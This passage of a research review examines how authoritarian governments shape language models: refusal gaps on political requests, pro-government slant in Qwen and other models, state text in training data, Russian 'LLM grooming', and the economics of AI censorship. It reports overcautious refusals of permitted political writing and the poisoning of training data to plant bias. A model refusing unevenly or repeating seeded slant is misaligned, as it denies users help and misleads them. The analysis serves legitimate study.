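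Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about restrictive countries and 16% of those about permissive ones. It wrote all five flyers the board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and 1%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 30% and 0%. GPT-5.2 refused both groups at almost the same rate, 24% and 23%, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash fulfilled every request. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at 35% and 7%, refused less often than Claude Sonnet 4. On this test, a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it treats authoritarian leaders in general.

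Some refusals seemed to follow foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the king, although nobody in the test was in Thailand. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes replied that it did not make such material about any political leader, but it made a flyer against Trump. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

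Taiwan also counts against a purely legal explanation. It protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above at least one of the restrictive countries. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive countries. Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive.

The board could not determine the causes, which may include training text, safety training and company policy. The sample of ten countries is also small. After adjusting for differences between models and countries, the odds of refusal were almost nine times as high for the restrictive countries, with an uncertainty range of about three to 27 times. Whatever the cause, the effect reaches people who don't live under censorship. An Australian planning a protest in Brisbane may get less help if it is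 against the Saudi government than if it is against the British government.

### From refusal to slant

Liu and colleagues found that the effect of organising was 29 points in Chinese, almost the same as in English. But the gap between requests set in China and requests set abroad was about 20 points in Chinese, compared with about 62 in English. The gap was smaller partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, meaning that they withheld help without openly refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23% of answers to the political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting them as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, though not to its size in English.

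If the preliminary coding of the Chinese answers holds up, counts of open refusals understate political control in the language that most Chinese people use. Pan and Xu, for example, identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in short answers. A long, polite reply about how to submit a suggestion to the government might contain neither phrase, though their accuracy measure would catch some evasions about facts.

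A model can go further and give a full answer that favours the government. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for such slant in seven Chinese and two Western models that accept pictures as well as text. They used 200 images on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the 1989 protests. In most tests they showed a model an image and asked what was in it, and in others they named a person or event and asked for an introduction. They counted an answer as slanted if it advanced the government's official account, for example by describing tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a military parade, or a detention centre in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre.

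Four of the models were successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which makes it possible to follow one developer over time.

| Model | Released | Answers refused | Answers with slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The newer Qwen models also wrote longer answers, typically about 800 characters, up from about 200, and a larger share of their slanted answers openly endorsed the government. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that Qwen was becoming freer. Yang and colleagues tried to detect control by searching for typical refusal phrases, but this caught 73% of refusals and fewer than 5% of slanted answers.

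China's limit on how many harmless questions a model may refuse gives developers a reason to make such a change, but the study can't show that this was Alibaba's reason. The versions differed in size and partly in design, and four are too few to establish a trend statistically. All four were small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, that people can run on their own computers. The large models behind the main Chinese chatbots may have developed differently.

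Slant is also much harder to recognise than refusal. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged all 21,708 answers, and three human experts judged a sample of 200. The experts' agreement was 0.97 on refusal but only 0.39 on slant, where 1 means perfect agreement. Both AI judges missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered slanted, so the true rates of slant are probably higher than those in the table.

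The measured gap between countries also depends on the judge. Claude rated 12.9% of the Chinese models' answers as slanted and 4.0% of the Western models', a ratio of about three. GPT-5.5 and the human experts found a ratio of only about 1.6, and with nine models the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was concentrated on sensitive images, however, which supports a political explanation. On those, the Chinese models slanted 18.4% of their answers and the Western models 5.9%. On less sensitive images, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the rates were 3.5% and 0.4%.

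The language of the question had a clearer effect. Models gave slanted answers to 16% of questions in Chinese and 6% in English, and the rate was higher in Chinese for every model, including the two Western ones. Similarly, in the study of state media that the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition. Pan and Xu, by contrast, found that language mattered much less than where a model came from. They measured refusals, so one possible explanation is that refusals depend mostly on how developers train a model to behave, while slant depends more on the text the model learned from. None of the studies tested this directly.

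Yang and colleagues also found more slant when they named a subject in words than when they showed a picture of it. With words, 36.5% of answers were slanted and another 25% were refusals. With pictures, only 9.8% were slanted. This may simply be because a model can't show a bias about a dissident whose face it doesn't recognise.

### What tests of slant can miss

Auditors can measure slant by making a model choose between fixed answers or by letting it write freely. Fixed answers are easy to count. The Oversight Board asked models for a yes or no to its questions about political opinions, such as whether the user should support a government or whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it.

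DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable answer about China all 60 times it answered, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 84% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's answers about Turkey were favourable only 2% of the time, so it did not favour authoritarian governments in general. Grok 4 Fast was favourable about China in 2% of its answers and about Taiwan in 49%. But it was also favourable about Chile in only 2% and about the United States in 3%, so its low figure for China may reflect a tendency to say no when asked whether to support a government, rather than a bias against China.

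Such a test can't measure the views of models that decline to answer. The models refused 41% of the opinion questions, at the same rate for permissive and restrictive countries, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused so often that the board could conclude little about their views. The overall result therefore mostly describes the models most willing to give opinions.

Counting only yes or no answers also hides the models' reasons. The models were less likely to recommend supporting restrictive governments, yet more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against them. Their explanations resolve this apparent contradiction. Of the 232 answers against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of such answers for permissive countries. "No, because the government is doing well" and "no, because the police may arrest you" count as the same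 answer, although only the first praises the government. But both discourage protest, and a government that mainly wants to prevent protests may not care which one its citizens read.

Free-form answers include the model's reasons, but someone then has to judge them. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tried to judge them without deciding what a neutral answer would be. They described imaginary violations of international law, such as war crimes, and asked a model to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend one of the sides. Then they swapped the two countries and asked again. An even-handed model should give an equivalent analysis both times. An AI judge scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15, with higher scores for larger differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame.

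Seven open-weight models from the United States, Europe and China all treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or peaceful neighbours such as France and Germany. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Google's Gemma to 2.1 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Two Qwen models were 1.6 and 2.4 points more uneven in comparisons involving China than in their other comparisons between countries in conflict or tension. The third Chinese model, MiniMax, showed no comparable increase, so the pattern may have more to do with Alibaba than with China.

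Much of Qwen's unevenness came from whether it accepted the question. In 22% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, the smaller Qwen model accepted the scenario when one country was the aggressor but rejected it, for example as factually wrong, when the other was. These rejections resemble the refutations Pan and Xu found. Excluding pairs with a refusal or a rejected scenario lowered the model's score from about 5.0 to 3.3.

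Models' free-form answers vary a lot even when nothing important in the prompt has changed. As a check, Abboud and colleagues kept the countries the same and reworded only the opening line of the prompt. On the scenarios about countries in conflict or tension, the average score was still 2.5, compared with 3.8 when they swapped the countries. About two thirds of what looked like bias was therefore ordinary inconsistency. Without this check, a researcher who compared one answer about Russia with one about Ukraine could easily mistake inconsistency for political bias.

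Determining which side a model favours is even harder. Over all seven models, the judge found that about three quarters of the pairs that favoured either the United States or China favoured the United States. When Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from the judge in a smaller sample, that lead almost disappeared. The judge may have been biased, or it may have needed the names to detect a real bias in the models.

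*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ideology more broadly and found that models from different parts of the world take different positions. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the influence of developers and their surroundings. Ko's 2026 benchmark is narrower. It tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty in two languages, and answers are checked for phrases that explicitly state a government's claim. Abboud and colleagues cite it as evidence that answers depend on the language and that some models assertively repeat positions close to a state's official one. Checking for listed phrases makes the judging more consistent but will miss slant expressed in other words.

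None of this evidence suggests that models already tailor their politics closely to each user, which would be the most useful kind of slant for a government with a divided public. When Abboud and colleagues told seven models the user's nationality, the answers often changed, but the average shift towards the user's country was tiny and statistically significant in only one model. A developer who wanted to tailor answers could draw on much more information, because users reveal far more than their nationality over months of conversation.

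### From a slanted answer to a changed mind

None of these audits measured what people believed after reading the models' answers. Yang and colleagues argue that a slanted answer is more dangerous than a refusal because the user doesn't know that anything is missing. This seems likely, and it fits Roberts's findings on censorship that people don't notice. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read slanted or neutral answers, then compare what the two groups believe.

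The percentages in an audit also apply to the auditors' questions, not to those of ordinary users. BaiChuan refused 60% of a list of questions that Pan and Xu had drawn largely from censored subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a person's questions touch on such subjects and the model slants a third of its answers to them. Fewer than one in a hundred of all its answers would be slanted, but someone who asks twenty questions a day would still read about one slanted answer a week, for years, and would have little reason to distrust it if the other answers were good.

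The effect also depends on what the user already knows. Pan and Xu point out that well-informed people often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, and learn little from the reply. People who ask out of ordinary curiosity and have no other account to compare with the answer stand to lose the most. Few of them would think to ask about the most sensitive events, so slant matters more for them in answers to everyday questions about history, the economy or a trip abroad, but the audits include few such questions.

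## Can a government influence models it does not control?

In the audit by Yang and colleagues, even Western models slanted their answers towards the Chinese government more often in Chinese than in English. China's rules do not bind the companies that built those models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the slant arises because the models learned their Chinese partly from text that the Chinese state wrote or selected. The paper reports six studies, five of them about China. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, so the argument depends on how well the results fit together.

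### State text in the training data

Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated media, meaning news that officials had scripted or selected, in 189 million Chinese-language web pages from CulturaX, a public training set. They compared the pages with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They counted a page as a match if it shared many five-word sequences with one of the articles. About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

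The 3.1 million matches are 41 times the number of pages in the set that come from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because it counts Wikipedia pages by web address but counts state text wherever its wording appears. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

Only about 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching pages shared only some passages with an article. The most likely explanation is that official wording spreads across the Chinese internet, often without anyone ordering it.

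OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state text in their models. A model can recite some of the text that appeared often in its training data. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models closely reproduced the real ending for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Given the start of a slogan about Xi's thought, one model continued it word for word to the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences".

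These percentages do not measure how much state text was in the models' training data. Models reproduce only a small part of what they learn, and the researchers deliberately chose common phrases. A model could also have learned a slogan from any of the many pages that repeat it. But the models could reproduce some three-sentence passages picked at random from widely printed scripted articles, which suggests that the training data included the articles themselves.

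The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese, using up to 64,000 documents. One version got scripted news, another got unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third got ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same post-training in English.

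After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original Llama almost 80% of the time when asked about China in Chinese. Training on the other two kinds of text also made the answers more pro-government, but to a lesser degree. The researchers also asked each version, once it had been trained on 64,000 documents, whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on web pages answered yes, as the original had. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

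The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective counts as much as a reversal. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect of a given amount of text. Llama was trained on the state articles last, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text, whereas commercial models are trained on these articles mixed in with trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but they present the experiment as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, not as an estimate of its strength in ChatGPT.

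### The same question in two languages

The extra training affected Llama's answers most in Chinese. It also affected them more in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than in languages such as Spanish. If commercial models had been trained on the same kind of text, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared the answers, which had been translated into a single language to hide the original one. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

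The researchers then used AI judges to compare answers from more models. The judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each company's pair, the more capable model had the larger gap.

A simpler explanation, which is probably partly right, is that people who write in Chinese tend to think better of China than people who write in English. Ordinary web pages also made Llama more favourable to China, but scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese news about similar events. Several commercial models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, though not about the United States or Britain. National pride would not explain the answers about North Korea, but Chinese state media's stance on foreign policy might.

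In the fifth study, Waight and colleagues replaced their own questions with questions people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The WildChat data also give a rare indication of how often people ask a chatbot about politics. Only an estimated 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations opened with a request related to Chinese politics. About half of these requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and about 30% were for information or an opinion. A slanted essay may influence more people than a slanted answer, because the user hands it to a teacher or colleague under their own name. These figures come from people who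 wanted free access to ChatGPT around 2023, who are not typical of Chinese speakers.

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, so that one government's media would dominate a model's training text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in its own language and in English, and compared the results with a press freedom index. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages, or were slightly more critical in the local one.

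This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. For instance, many of their languages have little text online, and a model might write blandly and politely in a language it handles poorly. In that case it should be polite about every country, but the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The original pattern also mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison.

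All the commercial models in the paper were old by the time *Nature* published it in May 2026, so the researchers repeated the recitation test and both comparisons between languages on newer ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that the findings "hold steady". GPT-5.5, asked about 38 countries, again favoured governments more in the local language where the press was less free. The project website's *Cross-National Audit* also covers GPT-5.4, two versions of Claude Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. A panel of six AI judges from different developers compares the answers. This improves on the paper, where a GPT model judged GPT models and a Claude model judged Claude models. The cause of the difference between languages is as hard to establish as before, because the companies still do not disclose their training data.

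Direct control is much more effective than this indirect influence. Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and an AI judge rated DeepSeek's answer as more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. But indirect influence costs a government almost nothing beyond what it already spends on its newspapers, and it reaches models that the government could never regulate. An American chatbot can describe the governments of Vietnam and Turkmenistan more favourably in Vietnamese or Turkmen without either country building a leading chatbot or passing a law about one.

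### Flooding the web on purpose

The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models, but they expect governments to start if they have not already.

A web page can influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer can collect it as training data, in which case it affects models released months or years later. Or the chatbot can find it by searching the web while it answers, so a news story can appear in answers within hours of being published.

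Russia may be trying to use both. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, concluded that the articles might be aimed at AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

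In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether the pro-Russian Pravda network was influencing chatbots. Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. In NewsGuard's widely repeated result, the chatbots gave the false version in 33% of their answers.

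In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that figure. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation.

They also ran their own test in April 2025, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known false claims that the press had widely debunked, and five closely followed very specific stories on Pravda sites, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site,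 but only four of these used it to support the claim.

All 34 citations came in answers to the specific questions. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would also have affected answers about the well-known claims. They think the chatbots cited Pravda because of data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search finds Pravda sites instead. A user would get the false version of a story only if they asked a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

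Most of the false answers did not visibly depend on the Pravda network. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, while almost all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Gemini may have picked up the claims in training or from other sites, or it may have made up answers that agreed with the question. Alyukov and colleagues cannot rule out the last explanation, though they note that several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions. Thirteen questions in English are also too few to say much about chatbots in general.

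Data voids and deliberate seeding are also compatible. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming to. The finding is that repetition achieves little for the Russian government on a subject the world's press is covering, such as who started the war in Ukraine, but may achieve something on subjects nobody else has written about, which fewer people ask about.

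Web search accounts for some of the recent rise in chatbots' false answers, but the rise is smaller than the headline figures suggest. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises a NewsGuard audit from August 2025, in which chatbots gave false information in response to 35% of questions on controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%. When searching the web, the chatbots sometimes mistook Russian imitations of established publications for the originals, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

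### Chatbots compared with search engines

Error rates like these mean little without knowing what people would otherwise have read. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with ordinary search in a test run jointly with NewsGuard. The researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the United States, all with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and recorded the AI summaries that the first three often show above their results.

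An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the story at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its source, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. Every chatbot rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often than either.

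This standard was generous to the search engines, because a single good link was enough to pass, even if it was ninth on the page and few users would have clicked on it. It was also generous to the chatbots. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunkings, but they were not complete failures either, and a hurried reader could easily believe the story.

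Google's AI summaries debunked the false stories most of the time, Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, and Bing for fewer than half. How often summaries appear affects how many people see a false claim, because users don't have to choose to use them. Summaries appear above the links users were looking for, and Google does not let users turn them off.

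Google objected that people rarely ask such questions, and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. The first objection is fair, and it applies equally to audits of Chinese models.

The chatbots seem to have done better than search engines because they were better at saying where a claim came from, not because they avoided state media, which both linked to at similar rates. When asked about a petition in Taiwan for the president's resignation, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media. Claude, however, cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones.

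### The most exposed languages and topics

NPR asked its questions in English, the language with the most independent reporting for a chatbot to find. In Lin and Blachez (2026), *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin about ten false claims that favoured China. When it asked as an ordinary user would, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The French developer Mistral's chatbot said in English that there was no credible evidence that millions had signed the Taiwanese petition, but in Mandarin it said that they had, and cited the state news agency Xinhua.

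The subject made more difference than the language. The chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan 33% of the time in English and 38% in Mandarin, compared with 15% and 25% for claims about the West. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot Pi, however, did worse in English than in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that the rates were higher for Taiwan because the international press reports little local news from there, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. This supports the idea of data voids, but there were only five claims on each subject, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

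An answer can use official phrasing even if it contains no false statement. Lin and Blachez found stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as the claim that American hegemony is over, in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

Smaller languages are more exposed to state influence than Chinese and Russian, which have plenty of text online from other sources. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for pages from state media websites in the FineWeb collections, which developers use for pretraining. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, but they record separately which outlets a government controls.

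| Language | Share of all pages that come from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |

In Chinese the share was only 0.2%. Li and colleagues counted pages by web address, so they missed official text copied onto other sites, which made up most of what Waight and colleagues found. The true shares for the languages in the table are therefore probably higher. Some of the Uyghur and Belarusian pages may also come from critics of Beijing and Minsk, because the study's database now classes the American agency that runs Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia as state-controlled.

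Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. A government with its own small language and a tightly controlled press meets all these conditions, while one that wants to change what Americans read in English meets very few.

Even in English, controlled outlets account for a growing share of the state media pages that Li and colleagues found, up from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent jump happened because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, while controlled outlets mostly did not. As a share of all English pages, those from controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%, while state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The larger change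 was the fall in pages from independent public broadcasters.

### What developers can do

One defence is to exclude the websites of state media and known propaganda networks. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites when its chatbot searches the web. But in the audit by Lin and Blachez, its chatbot repeated false claims 38% of the time across the two languages, close to DeepSeek's 40%.

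Blocking the sites that publish state-coordinated text does not remove copies of it on other sites. Only 12% of the matching pages in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed all of those sites would leave most of the state-coordinated text in place. Propaganda can also arrive through sources that no developer would want to block, such as Wikipedia. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, notes that some Wikipedia articles cite sites in the Pravda network.

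Developers could instead search their training data for wording from government-scripted articles, as Waight and colleagues did with 189 million pages. They would need a collection of scripted articles for each government, and such collections are rare. They would also need to search before training, because it is hard to remove the influence of particular texts from a finished model without making the model worse.

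Removing text also has drawbacks. Dropping every state outlet would delete more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb, including non-political reports. A model trained without any official statements could not describe a government's claims to users or recognise them on other sites. For small languages, it may be better to add text than to remove it, for instance by paying independent publishers that now block AI companies. Fact-checks seem particularly useful. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about research with colleagues that found models may answer questions about false claims much better when their training data includes articles debunking those claims.

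A company could also make its model answer the same way in every language, by translating questions into English internally or through extensive post-training. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the differences between languages, the most visible sign of the influence, without removing the influence itself. It would also make the influence harder for outsiders to detect, since they mainly look for it by comparing answers across languages.

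When a chatbot searches the web, the sources it reads can change its answer. Li and colleagues gave four older models state media articles to read, then asked them, in the languages of the claimant countries, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When a model read only articles from the country whose language the question was in, its answers differed more from one language to another. They differed most when the articles were in English and written for foreigners. When a model read articles from all the claimants together, its answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy.

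Alyukov and colleagues suggest warning users when a question falls into a data void, as some search engines already do, though inconsistently. Such warnings would suit the problem well because a chatbot can often detect that it has found only one kind of source, even if it cannot detect whether the source is lying. They would alert users to be careful about the subjects on which a foreign government is most likely to be believed.

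## Do language models make it cheaper to censor what people say to each other?

A government can also use a language model to read what people write to one another. The censor gives the model a post and an instruction, and the model returns a label, such as "calls for a protest", or a score for political sensitivity. Other software can then delete the post, show it to fewer people or send the author's name to the police. A model used this way is called a classifier. The people whose messages it sorts never interact with it and may not know it exists.

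### What it costs to read a million posts

Before language models, censors mostly combined keyword lists with human reviewers. They also used older classifiers, which work like spam filters and need many labelled examples of each kind of banned text. A language model can follow a written rule instead, so changing the policy may only require adding a sentence to its instructions.

| | Keyword list | Human reviewers | Language model |
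|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per post | Almost nothing | High | Low, but depends on the model |
| Coverage | Every post, but only listed phrases | A fraction of posts | Every post the censor can get hold of |
| Irony | Misses it | Usually understand it | Catches some of it |
| New code words | Misses them until someone lists them | Can often guess them | Often misses them until someone explains them |
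| Images | Only words that software extracts from them | Understand them | Can read many, if it accepts images |

Human reviewers in China are cheap. *The party's AI*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), examined 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At that pay, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each post and worked 176 hours a month would take almost 16 months to review a million posts and would earn between $6,600 and $13,300.

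Developers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Suppose a model reads 500 tokens per post, including its instructions, and writes ten. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, a small model would classify a million posts for $54. A leading model at $5 and $25 would cost $2,750. The small model would save more than 99% of the wages, and the leading one roughly 60% to 80%.

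Errors add to the cost of censorship. Suppose one post in a thousand breaks the rules, and the model catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. In a million posts, it would flag 950 correctly and 19,980 wrongly, so more than 19 in 20 flags would be mistakes. A person could check all the flagged posts in about 58 hours for $140 to $280, which would be most of the total cost if the small model were used.

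On a service that carries a billion messages a day, having people read every message would take about 470,000 reviewers and cost $2.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year. If a small language model flagged messages first, checking only the flagged ones would take about 10,000 reviewers, and the model would cost $20 million a year.

### Was labour the limit?

Censors in earlier dictatorships could read books and newspapers, but they had too few officials to monitor everyone's letters and conversations. They relied instead on informers and on people being too frightened to speak. The shortage of officials gave some protection to people nobody had thought to watch. That protection disappears if software can read each message for a few thousandths of a cent.

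*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) applies this argument to a Chinese law that came into effect in the summer of 2026. Among other things, the law bans parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could realistically do the work of enforcing rules this broad.

However, China was already monitoring a great deal of online speech without language models. The censors King and colleagues studied in 2011 made most of their deletions within a day of posting. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people are employed to monitor online opinion. Cheap automatic filters also existed long before language models, so comparing a model with a human reader exaggerates what the model adds.

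A lack of money does not seem to have stopped China from reading more of what people say to each other. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent $198.5 billion on domestic security in 2019. Even the half a million reviewers in the example would add less than 3% to that. Finding and training so many people, and getting them to apply constantly changing rules consistently, would probably be harder than paying them. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, says it is still unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the total cost. Much of any saving would go to the internet companies, which pay for their own reviewers.

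We therefore expect language models to make the most difference where nobody was reading before, such as in private chats or in countries that could not have afforded China's system.

### Claims, plans and a leak

Much of what outsiders know about AI censorship in China comes from the companies that sell it. Smaller platforms need the software to police their users, and the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes monitoring and managing public opinion as a large for-profit industry. According to Ryan and colleagues, Tencent advertises a system that gives users risk scores and can check group chats and internal announcements in workplace software. Eefung, a smaller firm, says one of its products makes writing reports on public opinion more than ten times as efficient. These are marketing claims and may be exaggerated.

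China's state news agency, Xinhua, makes similar claims. Its report on the 2026 campaign against misuse of AI said that Douyin, Weibo and other platforms had strengthened software that examines several kinds of media, and that officials in Beijing had told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material. Platforms could also use better detection on political posts.

Most of the evidence on minority languages concerns plans and research. Ryan and colleagues found that commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek, are poor at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which have too few speakers to make developing models for them profitable. The state is paying for the work instead. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and wants to use them to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform".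 In September 2025 China Mobile's Tibet branch sought a contractor to move a Tibetan model to new servers. The notice shows that a model existed, but not that anyone was using it to read messages. Companies were still advertising for human reviewers who knew Uyghur and Tibetan.

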